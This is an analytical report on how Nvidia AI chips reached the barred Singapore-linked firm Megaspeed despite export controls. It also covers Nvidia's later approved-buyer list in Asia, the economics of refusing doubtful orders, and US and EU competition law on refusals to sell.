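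US investigators suspect Megaspeed of sending chips to China, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia chips still reached Megaspeed after Nvidia refused to sell to it, whether or not they went on to China.

### A new owner, a new partner

Megaspeed began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming company. In October 2023 the United States extended its AI chip controls to firms headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later, ownership of Megaspeed passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, who became one of Megaspeed's top executives, to a newly incorporated firm in Singapore. Four days after the transfer, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), written for the Council on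 Foreign Relations by former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, gives this account based on New York Times reporting.

McGuire adds that Megaspeed had no customers then and had never run a data centre. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. Its cash would have bought about 127 of the GB300 chips it imported two years later, which cost about $45,000 each. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has since acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia processors, and values its Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion.

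Such a small company could have bought so much lawfully. The Chinese technology company Alibaba committed to becoming Megaspeed's main customer, and lenders then provided billions of dollars. Many data centres are built with borrowed money for one big tenant, and US rules at the time did not generally stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad. But Megaspeed could lawfully buy the chips without a licence only if its ultimate parent was not in China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, was still using Megaspeed as an example of opaque ownership in September 2026.

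### When Nvidia stopped selling, and why

*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) summarises a joint statement on the case that the Justice and Commerce Departments published in November 2026. The departments said their inquiry began in 2024, Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June. Around the same time, BIS agents checked on Megaspeed's chips and interviewed Alice Huang.

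The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reported that US workers also found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in boxes at a technology park in Malaysia.

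Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave House members a different date. He said he directed the company to block Megaspeed in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Both dates could be right if Nvidia stopped new sales in June and extended the block in October, when the New York Times published its investigation. If only the later date is right, Nvidia may have kept selling to Megaspeed for four months after it refused the inspection.

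Accounts of why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed also vary. In about August 2026, Teter reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had dropped Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang. On 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang told House members that he did not recall why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed or what due diligence it had done, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Two days later, he told the Senate that the reason was the refused inspection. His critics wrote the committee's summaries, so the full transcripts are a better guide to his exact words.

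The table shows how well the evidence supports each of the main claims.

| Claim | Basis | Dispute or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 | Joint statement by two departments | None in public |
| Nvidia barred Megaspeed in June 2025 | Joint statement and Nvidia | Teter dates his order to October |
| Megaspeed changed owners days before its certification | New York Times reporting | Jensen Huang recalls only a Singaporean owner |
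| Megaspeed imported 17,544 chips in November 2025 | Trade records found by Bloomberg | An import to Malaysia does not prove diversion |
| Aivres, a California server maker, supplied Megaspeed after the ban | McGuire's suggestion | No public proof |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | Suspicion of US investigators | Megaspeed denies it, and Nvidia says it found no evidence |

### What a careful seller would have done

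Even before BIS published its red flags for AI chips in May 2025, sellers had to ask questions when something about a deal looked wrong. Megaspeed gave them reasons to ask from the start.

| Date | Warning sign | What a careful seller would have done |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | A new Singaporean owner, just after a rule aimed at Chinese-owned firms | Traced the ownership to the top before certifying the company |
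| End of 2023 | Few assets and no customers | Asked who would pay for the chips and who would use them |
| 2024 | Purchases growing quickly, and a US inquiry | Compared each order with the power and space in its data centres |
| June 2025 | A refusal to let Nvidia inspect boxed servers | Stopped supplying it and told the assemblers |
| October to December 2025 | Press reports about its ownership, and imports beyond its declared capacity | Recounted its chips from the assemblers' records |

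The warning signs in 2023 justified questioning Megaspeed more than refusing to sell to it. Many cloud companies were new, and Megaspeed might have produced convincing papers showing a Singaporean owner. Nvidia was in a better position to ask than most sellers because Megaspeed wanted Nvidia's certification as well as its chips. Jensen Huang could not recall any due diligence, which does not show that there was none, but Nvidia could settle the question by publishing what it asked in November 2023.

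The refused inspection was much more serious. Nvidia says it responded by refusing further sales, as BIS's instructions require. But according to Stanciuc, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, so an assembler that looked it up would have found an endorsement from Nvidia.

The assemblers soon had warnings of their own. In October 2025, Senator Cotton's office wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to US chip companies. By December, according to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg was reporting that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data centres could hold. Whoever supplied the chips that arrived in November 2025 would struggle to claim that nothing about the buyer had looked odd, though it may have a partial defence if it had agreed the sale much earlier.

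### How a barred buyer keeps buying

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through other companies, so barring a customer only from Nvidia's own sales closes off a small part of the market. Suppose a barred cloud company wants 10,000 chips, Nvidia supplies five assemblers with 4,000 chips each per quarter, and no government list stops them from selling to the company. It could still buy all 10,000 from the assemblers within a quarter.

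- **Nvidia tells nobody about the ban.** The company orders 2,000 chips from each assembler and has all 10,000 within a quarter. Nvidia still collects its price for every chip.
- **Nvidia tells all five assemblers, and four obey.** The company can get at most 4,000 chips a quarter from the fifth, so it has to wait until the third quarter for the last of them. It probably also has to pay more, because the fifth assembler must turn away its other customers.
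- **Nvidia also stops supplying any assembler that ignores the ban.** The fifth assembler sells one quarter's chips before Nvidia finds out. The company ends up with 4,000 chips, and no assembler will now deal with it openly.

The company would next order through a front. If each of the five assemblers independently has a 10% chance of missing the deception, there is a 41% chance that at least one will miss it. With 20 possible sellers, the chance rises to 88%. The Japanese front company in the Supermicro case was allegedly an attempt to do this.

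Nvidia may not have got past the first of these stages. Teter indicated that it may not have told the assemblers about its sales block. It is unclear from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary whether he meant the 2025 block or a wider one, which since November has also covered firms linked to Alice Huang.

Aivres is the best-known of the possible suppliers. The US put its Chinese parent, Inspur, on the Entity List in 2023, and Inspur then renamed its American subsidiary Aivres, according to the OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026). Asia Times cites a New York Times finding that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. McGuire describes Aivres as a primary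 supplier to Megaspeed before the ban and says it was "potentially" a source of the later chips.

Aivres, a server maker with a Chinese parent, could buy the chips without a licence because it is in California. A sale to an Inspur subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed one. Aivres then became the exporter, and its sale to Megaspeed seemed to need no licence because Megaspeed had a Singaporean owner on paper, even though its anchor customer was Chinese.

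### Four ways to make a refusal stick

The cheapest fix is for Nvidia to **share its do-not-sell list** with every assembler. A notice could alert a suspect during an investigation, though Megaspeed already knew that officials were interested in it, because BIS agents had interviewed Alice Huang at about the time of the ban. The buyer may also be innocent, so Nvidia could tell assemblers only that its chips must not go to the named company, without accusing it of anything.

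A shared list also needs to include a refused customer's affiliates. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, but Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that Nvidia was learning about other affiliates from the press. Assemblers may already have some of these affiliates as customers, so they should share information with Nvidia as well as receive it.

A **pass-down clause** would give the list legal force. Each assembler would promise not to supply anyone on it and to require the same promise from its own customers. Such clauses usually weaken with each resale, as the European ban on re-export to Russia does. But the companies selling to Megaspeed were often Nvidia's direct customers, so Nvidia could have enforced the promise by withholding chips. The clause would achieve little if Nvidia were unwilling to punish a large buyer, and Aivres seems to have been one.

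**Tracing serial numbers** would show Nvidia which assembler had sold to a barred buyer. Nvidia already compares the chips it finds in Megaspeed's data centres with its shipment records, and Huang testified that this had turned up no evidence of diversion. But those records may have been badly incomplete. Bloomberg found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, its figure was 50,000 too low. If chips are missing from the records, comparing inventories against them can't show whether those chips were diverted.

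Nvidia would get a fuller list if each assembler had to report the serial number and buyer of every chip it sold. Labels can be copied, so its inspectors would also need to see machines running. Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), mentions a new technology called Fleet Intelligence that is meant to help detect smuggling, but does not explain how it works. Software cannot report on a server that is switched off in a box, so Nvidia would still have to send people to count these servers.

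**Closing the US-subsidiary gap** would take an official rule. BIS, or Congress if BIS lacks the power, could require a licence for sales of AI chips inside the United States to companies with a Chinese parent. BIS could instead send Aivres an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for its exports. The letter would be quicker, but it would bind only Aivres and not cover chips that stayed in American data centres for Chinese users. Both measures depend on knowing who owns the buyer, and a Chinese parent could sell its American subsidiary to a friendly owner, much as Megaspeed changed hands in 2023.

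Nvidia did not need to wait for either. No law required it to sell chips to Aivres, and it could have refused to supply Aivres unless Aivres named its customers.

Of the four, sharing the list would probably have done the most to stop the chips that arrived in November 2025. It would have taken one message, and an assembler that shipped after receiving it could not have claimed ignorance. The serial-number reports would help more against front companies, because they would let Nvidia see when several small buyers were sending their chips to the same building.

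### How far Nvidia answers for its customers' sales

Huang repeated his earlier claim that there was no evidence of diversion in a Bloomberg interview in November 2025, according to a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Nvidia in June 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Nvidia had already barred Megaspeed by then, and the $787 million of chips arrived that same month. On 3 December 2026, Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that computers "are being smuggled with our chips in it".

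Huang's defence was that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell the finished machines to others. He repeatedly told senators that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how chips move through the supply chain, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). McGuire took him to mean that he could not be held accountable for who his customers sold to.

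Nvidia's control over chip allocation gives it more influence over the assemblers' sales than Huang's answer suggests. He is right, though, that Nvidia cannot watch every resale, and no general rule makes it responsible for all of them.

His written statement is more careful, saying he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. That leaves out sales by the assemblers. It also sets a lower standard than the law, which counts awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge. NPR reports that Huang learned of the US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, but an investigation alone may not make diversion highly probable. The refused inspection is stronger evidence, so sales that Nvidia made or helped others make after it will matter more legally.

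In *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, an edited transcript from Decoding Fox News (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen asks why Nvidia supplied Megaspeed while American companies were waiting for the same chips. Huang replies that America is a large part of the market but not all of it. Van Hollen's question matters because, with American buyers waiting, refusing Megaspeed would have cost Nvidia little.

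Senator Ruben Gallego asked about the change of ownership and the October 2023 rule. Huang said he had never heard of the earlier holding company and that the ban was "not because of ownership", according to the Decoding Fox News transcript of the hearing's third hour. That answer may help Nvidia less than he intended, since a seller had to know who owned Megaspeed to tell whether a sale needed a licence. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto said she could not tell whether she was seeing "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". House chairmen Moolenaar and Mast used "willful blindness" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). To prove willful blindness in the legal sense, prosecutors would need evidence that Huang deliberately avoided the facts, not just that he had a poor memory.

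Huang has also admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He says he does not believe she was an intelligence asset, and Beijing calls the allegation baseless. The compliance concern is whether the relationship won Megaspeed easier treatment. He testified that the affair began in late 2024, about a year after Nvidia certified the company. If that date is right, the affair cannot explain the certification. He also said his business team managed the account throughout.

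The events of 2025 are more troubling. Teter learned that Jensen Huang and two senior sales executives had met with Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer and discussed Singapore's investigation of her. Teter then asked BIS officials about their own investigation of Megaspeed, and they told him it would be "highly unusual" to share such information. When House members asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility". His answer is far from proof, but a compliance department should not have to work out whether its chief executive is helping a suspect customer.

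The inquiry will continue. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear on 17 December (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). Senator Pete Ricketts called for the committee to subpoena Nvidia's board members (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

### McGuire's case against leaving it to companies

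McGuire thinks the hearings pointed to "a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia" and showed the danger of outsourcing export enforcement to private companies. He wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to each data centre. The missing 50,000 chips are evidence for his view, because officials who relied on Nvidia's count would have had the wrong total.

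The government's record in this case weakens the argument somewhat, because it suggests that a government may tolerate a bad customer for diplomatic reasons, much as a company may for revenue. Officials started investigating in 2024 and knew about the boxed servers by mid-2025. Nvidia says it asked the government whether it had to cut off Megaspeed and was told no. Commerce did not put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List until a filing on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia says it acted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Lutnick for the delay. President Trump defended Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China.

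McGuire also questioned whether the listing would work. Earlier listings aimed at AI chips carried a footnote stating that they covered foreign-made products containing US technology. This one has no such footnote, and most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS replied that exporting advanced chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever they are made, because its existing rules cover them. A supplier that relied on the missing footnote would be taking a large risk, though a short amendment would remove the doubt.

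Between Nvidia's ban and its own listing, BIS could have acted without a public dispute by sending each major assembler a private red flag letter in June 2025. The letters would have made it very hard for the assemblers to keep selling to Megaspeed. Such letters are confidential, so BIS may have sent some, but any it sent did not stop the chips that arrived in November. Ricketts proposed a bill that would have imposed interim restrictions on Megaspeed and given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list it. A general rule of that kind would suit cases where a designer has refused a customer and BIS is still investigating.

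### Nvidia's new compliance posts

Nvidia has since set up a board committee for national security and export control, and has a new chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, according to Huang's written statement. The board already had an audit committee. In a June letter, Warren asked whether that committee had reviewed customer checks after the Supermicro indictment, used outside auditors, or seen any records supporting the claim that there was "no evidence" of diversion. The new committee will be useful if it asks for those records itself.

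It is harder to decide whom the compliance officer should report to. Nvidia plans to have the officer report to both Huang and the board. The practical reason to include Huang is that a chief executive can stop a large sale the same day, while a board meets only occasionally. But he was personally involved with an executive of the customer that the officer must now investigate. The board might also find it hard to overrule him because, under pressure from Trump, it took him back in November, 11 days after he resigned.

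The previous arrangement did not keep compliance separate enough either. Huang testified that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer due diligence, but as general counsel Teter also had to defend the company. Teter told House members he believed Huang had withheld information from him. A separate compliance officer would remove the conflict between Teter's two roles. In case Huang withholds information, the officer also needs direct access to the committee, and Huang should not be able to dismiss the officer without the committee's consent. The committee could start by asking every assembler for its own records of sales to Megaspeed and comparing the total with Nvidia's.

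## Nvidia's approved-buyer list in Asia and the costs of refusing sales

When Nvidia barred Megaspeed, other doubtful buyers in the region could keep ordering until Nvidia found a reason to bar them too. By July 2026 Nvidia had instead limited AI chip sales in part of Asia to a list of approved buyers, which left out more than half of its earlier customers there.

The Financial Times disclosed the list, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Other outlets repeated its report without independently confirming it, and Nvidia did not comment publicly at the time.

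### How buyers got onto the list

Nvidia tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, the places that had come up most often in smuggling cases, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* describes Nvidia staff visiting customers' data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing end users. Excluded firms can reapply if they make changes, but Nvidia has not published its criteria, so they may have to guess what to change.

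*Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia had previously authorised the firms it removed. Many of them had apparently been cleared under weaker checks.

These checks are better than the ones smugglers beat in 2024 by copying serial numbers. A site visit can expose a front company that has no data centre, and an interview with the end user bypasses a distributor that does not want to name its customers. The checks work less well when the owner of a real data centre moves the servers a few months later.

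An approved-buyer list also deals better with new front companies than a do-not-sell list does. Nvidia can bar a suspect firm by name only after someone has identified it, whereas an approved-buyer list excludes a newly registered firm by default. The foundry rule's presumption works in much the same way, except that BIS imposed it and Nvidia drew up its own list.

The list would be much less effective if it covered only Nvidia's own sales. The Next Web and Tom's Hardware don't say whether assemblers such as Supermicro and Dell must turn away the same firms. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told its partners to improve their export compliance, but a partner can do that and still accept a buyer that Nvidia would refuse.

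Both outlets report that Nvidia acted under pressure from Washington, though no agency has published an order requiring the list. Nvidia can refuse a sale without a committee's approval, which an Entity List designation requires. The Next Web describes a government that "would rather not write the list itself". This arrangement is quick, but an excluded firm has no official decision to challenge.

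The approved-buyer list did not end the pressure on Nvidia. In October 2026, US officials reportedly highlighted gaps in the company's due diligence, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). The list would not by itself fix two weaknesses exposed by the Megaspeed case: Nvidia's incomplete records of what assemblers sold and its poor knowledge of customers' affiliates. *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (The National, 2026) reported that Nvidia went further in late November, about four months after the list became public, and halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

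### What one refused order costs

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders $100 million worth of chips and Nvidia has doubts about it. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, of 74.8%. At 75%, the chips would cost $25 million to make and the sale would bring in $75 million of gross profit. Nvidia would spend the same on research and administration whether or not it made the sale.

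| State of the market | What happens to the chips | Nvidia's loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce | Another buyer takes them a month later at a 1% discount | About $1.8 million |
| Chips are plentiful and Nvidia has not made these yet | Nvidia never makes them | $75 million |
| Chips are plentiful and Nvidia has already made these | Nobody buys them | $100 million |

In the case where chips are scarce, the discount costs Nvidia $1 million, and a month's delay costs it about $0.8 million, assuming a 10% annual cost of capital. In the last case, Nvidia has already spent the $25 million, so it loses the full sale price.

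Nvidia usually won't be certain of finding another buyer for chips it hasn't made yet. If the chance of finding one is 95%, the expected loss is 0.95 × $1.8 million + 0.05 × $75 million, or about $5.5 million. At 50%, it is about $38 million. Even a 5% risk of having no other buyer therefore adds more to the expected loss than the discount or the delay.

### Whether chips are scarce

For now, Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes. In August 2026 it said it could supply only about 70% of what customers wanted (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*). Chief financial officer Colette Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*). In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast for that year to about 75% (EconoTimes,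 2026, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*).

Taken literally, the August figure means customers want 100 chips for every 70 Nvidia can deliver. Nvidia could refuse buyers who account for 30 of those 100 and still sell every chip it can deliver. The real margin is probably smaller, because customers who expect a shortage often order more than they need. Older chips may also be easier to get than new ones.

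Nvidia's results support the same conclusion. In the quarter that ended in October, the first full one after the list became public, revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter, to $115.8 billion. Revenue might have grown faster without the list, but with supply this tight, probably not by much.

The revenue that the excluded firms had brought in is harder to estimate. Customers headquartered outside the United States accounted for 31% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, down from 41% in 2025 and 48% in 2024. The excluded firms' own purchases must have been a small part of that 31%, which also covers Europe, Taiwan and China. But Nvidia classifies revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered, so chips it sold to Supermicro count as American revenue even if the servers went to a firm in Malaysia.

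Outsiders can't calculate what the list cost Nvidia from revenue figures based on headquarters, or from its older figures based on invoices. In fiscal 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers billed in Singapore, but less than 2% of revenue came from shipments there, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026). Nvidia could publish data-centre sales by the country where the servers are installed, but it would first have to find out where they are.

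Nvidia's chips may not stay scarce. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If demand fell suddenly, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers much of that money, and refusing some orders would cost it nearly the full sale price. Its managers would then face the most pressure to relax the checks.

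### Vetting and lost customers

Checking buyers costs little compared with what Nvidia earns from them. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia's total selling, general and administrative costs were $1.3 billion, or 1.6% of revenue (Nvidia, 2026). If it had to vet 500 buyers in Asia and spent $1 million a year on each, enough for several visits and an outside auditor, the total would be $500 million a year. That is less than 1% of its $77.5 billion operating income in the October quarter alone.

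Nvidia may find it harder to hire trained investigators than to pay for them. It needs people who speak the local language, understand company registers and can tell whether a data centre is really running. Their checks also delay orders from honest customers.

A refused customer may also never come back. Suppose the Malaysian company would have bought $100 million worth of chips a year for four years after the shortage ended, giving Nvidia $300 million of gross profit in total. If there is a 50% chance that chips are plentiful in those years, and a 50% chance that the refusal has driven the company away for good, the expected loss is $75 million, far more than the $1.8 million Nvidia loses immediately.

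Caro points out that customers' dependence on Nvidia's software makes them less likely to leave, even for cheaper chips. If the chance of losing the Malaysian company permanently is 10%, the expected loss falls to $15 million. The right to reapply should also help, if Nvidia answers in months rather than years. Holding an order while Nvidia asks questions is therefore cheap, but permanently dropping an honest customer may be expensive.

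Refusing small buyers also makes Nvidia depend more on large ones. In the October quarter, hyperscale customers, which run the largest clouds, accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, or 56%. If Nvidia moved $5 billion of chips from smaller buyers to these companies, their share would rise to about 60%. Several of them, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips and could use them to bargain for lower prices.

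Nvidia therefore has reason to want more small customers. Its sales to smaller clouds, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled in a year, while its total data-centre revenue roughly doubled. Some of the fastest-growing buyers have the shortest histories, which makes them the hardest to check.

### Fines, investigations and lost licences

Nvidia may avoid a penalty by refusing a doubtful sale. The maximum civil fine on a $100 million order would be $200 million. If a fine of that size were the only risk, refusing the order would make financial sense when the chance of being fined was above 0.9% during a chip shortage, or above 37.5% when chips were plentiful.

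The actual chance may be lower than either figure. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the buyer will divert the chips, a 25% chance that someone will detect it, and a 10% chance that BIS can then prove that Nvidia knew. Multiplying these gives 0.75%, so the expected fine is $1.5 million, slightly less than the cost of refusing the order, even in a shortage. This calculation applies only to doubtful sales, because Nvidia must by law refuse an order once it is aware of a high probability of diversion.

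Politics may lower the chance further. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports a source's claim that cases "died inside Commerce", and that department investigators turned to the FBI. If the claim is true, a company that expected weak enforcement would have been right for a while. Vice President JD Vance said on 7 December that Huang was not under federal investigation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026).

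Even if BIS proves nothing, a diversion that becomes public may expose Nvidia to demands for records, delays to its licence applications and lawsuits from shareholders who say it misled them. If these cost $100 million, the 7.5% chance of a detected diversion adds $7.5 million to the expected penalty, raising it to $9 million. That is well above the cost of briefly holding an order in a shortage, but far below the $75 million that Nvidia would lose by refusing the order when chips were plentiful.

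If these guesses are roughly right, caution is in Nvidia's interest only while chips are scarce. The government would need to make penalties larger or more certain before the next glut, when companies would be most tempted to accept doubtful orders. Senator Tim Scott has asked whether American companies can be trusted with the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The leaders of two House committees want new export control legislation this year. A company that refused doubtful buyers early would have a better argument against strict new rules.

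Government approval does not remove the political risk either. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee held approved sales against Nvidia. The committee said the company sold at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military after the Commerce Department approved the sales.

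### What honest buyers lose

Suppose Nvidia had 100 customers in the three countries, ten of which were diverting chips, and it excluded 55. Even if those 55 included all ten smugglers, the other 45, or 82% of the excluded firms, would not have been smuggling. For most of the excluded firms to be smugglers, at least 28 of the 100 customers would have had to be diverting chips.

Nvidia would still have been right to exclude some of the other 45. A few may have had a Chinese ultimate parent and no licence. Others may have had too little electricity to run the chips they ordered, or refused to name their tenants. But a Malaysian or Singaporean operator may lose its supply because of what The Next Web calls "a shareholder it cannot easily explain".

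A cloud company without chips still has to pay for its buildings and power connections. If it has borrowed $200 million at 8%, a six-month wait costs $8 million in interest, and its customers may go elsewhere. In a shortage, Nvidia loses perhaps $1.8 million by refusing the same company a $100 million order. The buyer therefore bears most of the cost of a mistaken refusal, so Nvidia has too little reason to avoid such mistakes when chips are scarce.

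An honest firm may also struggle to find anyone to vouch for it. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports Minister Johari Abdul Ghani as saying that Malaysian authorities lack proper records of who buys AI chips in the country. A Malaysian register of data centres, listing their owners and the number of chips installed, would help honest firms apply and help the government enforce its rules.

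Nvidia could reduce the harm by telling firms which facts they had failed to prove. It has good reason to keep some details secret, such as its thresholds for site visits, but a smuggler gains little from learning that a buyer must identify its owners, show that its site has enough power and name its main tenants.

### Whether refused buyers turn to AMD or Huawei

The Next Web expects the list to send business to anyone who can supply comparable computing power with fewer checks, which it says increasingly means Chinese chipmakers. This seems unlikely to happen quickly, because suppliers that cannot meet demand at home have little to sell to data centres in countries such as Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware, one technology executive told the Financial Times that China's domestic suppliers had sold out and that Chinese buyers were considering less powerful chips.

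The risk is greater over several years. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese companies held 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. That shift came after export controls and Beijing's efforts to promote domestic chips, so it does not show that refusing individual buyers in Southeast Asia has the same effect. Still, a cloud company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips will have less reason to return to Nvidia.

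AMD could take over some orders sooner, since it sells powerful chips and already supplies many of the same assemblers. But US export rules apply to AMD too, and it would have to ask about the same owners and data centre. If AMD did not know that Nvidia had refused the buyer, it might miss a warning sign. Competition law makes it risky for the two companies to prevent this by comparing lists.

### When US law forbids a refusal

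American companies are generally free to choose their customers. The main authority is *United States v. Colgate* (1919), in which a soap maker had refused to supply dealers who sold below its suggested prices. The Supreme Court upheld a seller's "independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal" and said a seller may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. On this basis, Nvidia may drop a distributor for careless checks without proving that it broke the law.

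The *Colgate* rule covers decisions that a company makes alone. In *United States v. Parke, Davis* (1960), a drug company pressed its wholesalers to cut off shops that sold its vitamins at a discount. The Court held that the company had gone beyond simply refusing to sell and had created an unlawful combination with the wholesalers. Nvidia would likewise go beyond *Colgate* if it got Supermicro and Dell to promise not to supply a barred buyer.

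Such a promise would probably still be lawful. Parke, Davis was trying to keep prices up, and Nvidia's rule would not have that aim. Since *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), courts have judged most non-price restrictions between a maker and its dealers by weighing their benefits and harms to competition. A rule against supplying likely smugglers would do little harm to competition among lawful sellers. A buyer in Kuala Lumpur would find the rule even harder to challenge, because American antitrust law does not generally cover foreign sales that cause no harm in the United States.

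An agreement between Nvidia and AMD to boycott careless distributors would be much riskier. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. They argued that they were stopping wrongful copying, but the Supreme Court said that even illegal copying would not justify the boycott. Chip designers therefore could not safely rely on a good motive. It would be safer for each to report its suspicions to BIS, which can then send its own letters to every supplier.

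A dominant company has less freedom to refuse sales, because the Court in *Colgate* made an exception for a seller that acts with the purpose of creating or keeping a monopoly. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the Court held that the only daily newspaper in an Ohio town had unlawfully attempted to monopolise by refusing advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a nearby radio station. If Nvidia removed a cloud company from its list for buying AMD chips and called the reason compliance, it would risk the same ruling. Internal emails showing that it had approved similar firms that bought only from Nvidia would be strong evidence against it.

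Government pressure is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from liability for fixing prices merely because officials had known about the scheme or tacitly approved it. A legal duty to refuse a sale protects a company far better than an official's request, so if BIS wants Nvidia to drop a particular distributor, it can reduce Nvidia's legal risk by sending an "is informed" letter.

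### Selective distribution and dominant firms in Europe

EU competition law would matter if Nvidia extended its list to Europe or if refusals elsewhere affected competition in the EU. Singapore, Malaysia and Japan have their own competition laws, and each covers at least some refusals by powerful companies.

EU law allows selective distribution, in which a supplier chooses its dealers by specified criteria and forbids them to sell to unapproved resellers. Under *Metro v Commission* (1977), such a system does not restrict competition if the supplier uses objective standards of quality and applies them equally to every dealer. Later cases also require that the product need such a system and that the standards go no further than necessary. Export checks on a distributor could meet these conditions, because a dealer selling AI servers has to be able to tell who is buying them.

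A separate EU regulation exempts many distribution agreements from closer review, but only if neither the supplier nor the buyer has more than 30% of its market. Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips is almost certainly higher, so Nvidia would have to justify its system on the facts.

Nvidia's system could be lawful even if its criteria were unpublished. In *Auto 24 v Jaguar Land Rover* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that the precise content of the "specified criteria" in the exemption for car dealers must be verifiable, but that the supplier need not publish them. Nvidia could therefore keep its vetting manual confidential and still show it to a judge. It would struggle to meet this test if it had no manual and had only made a series of individual decisions.

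EU rules on selective distribution mainly protect resellers, but Nvidia's list also excludes companies that want the chips for themselves. European regulators take a harsh view of bans on approved dealers selling to end users. They recognise exceptions for real legal or safety reasons, such as a public ban on selling dangerous substances to certain customers. Nvidia would have a better case for barring named end users if it could point to a specific export rule.

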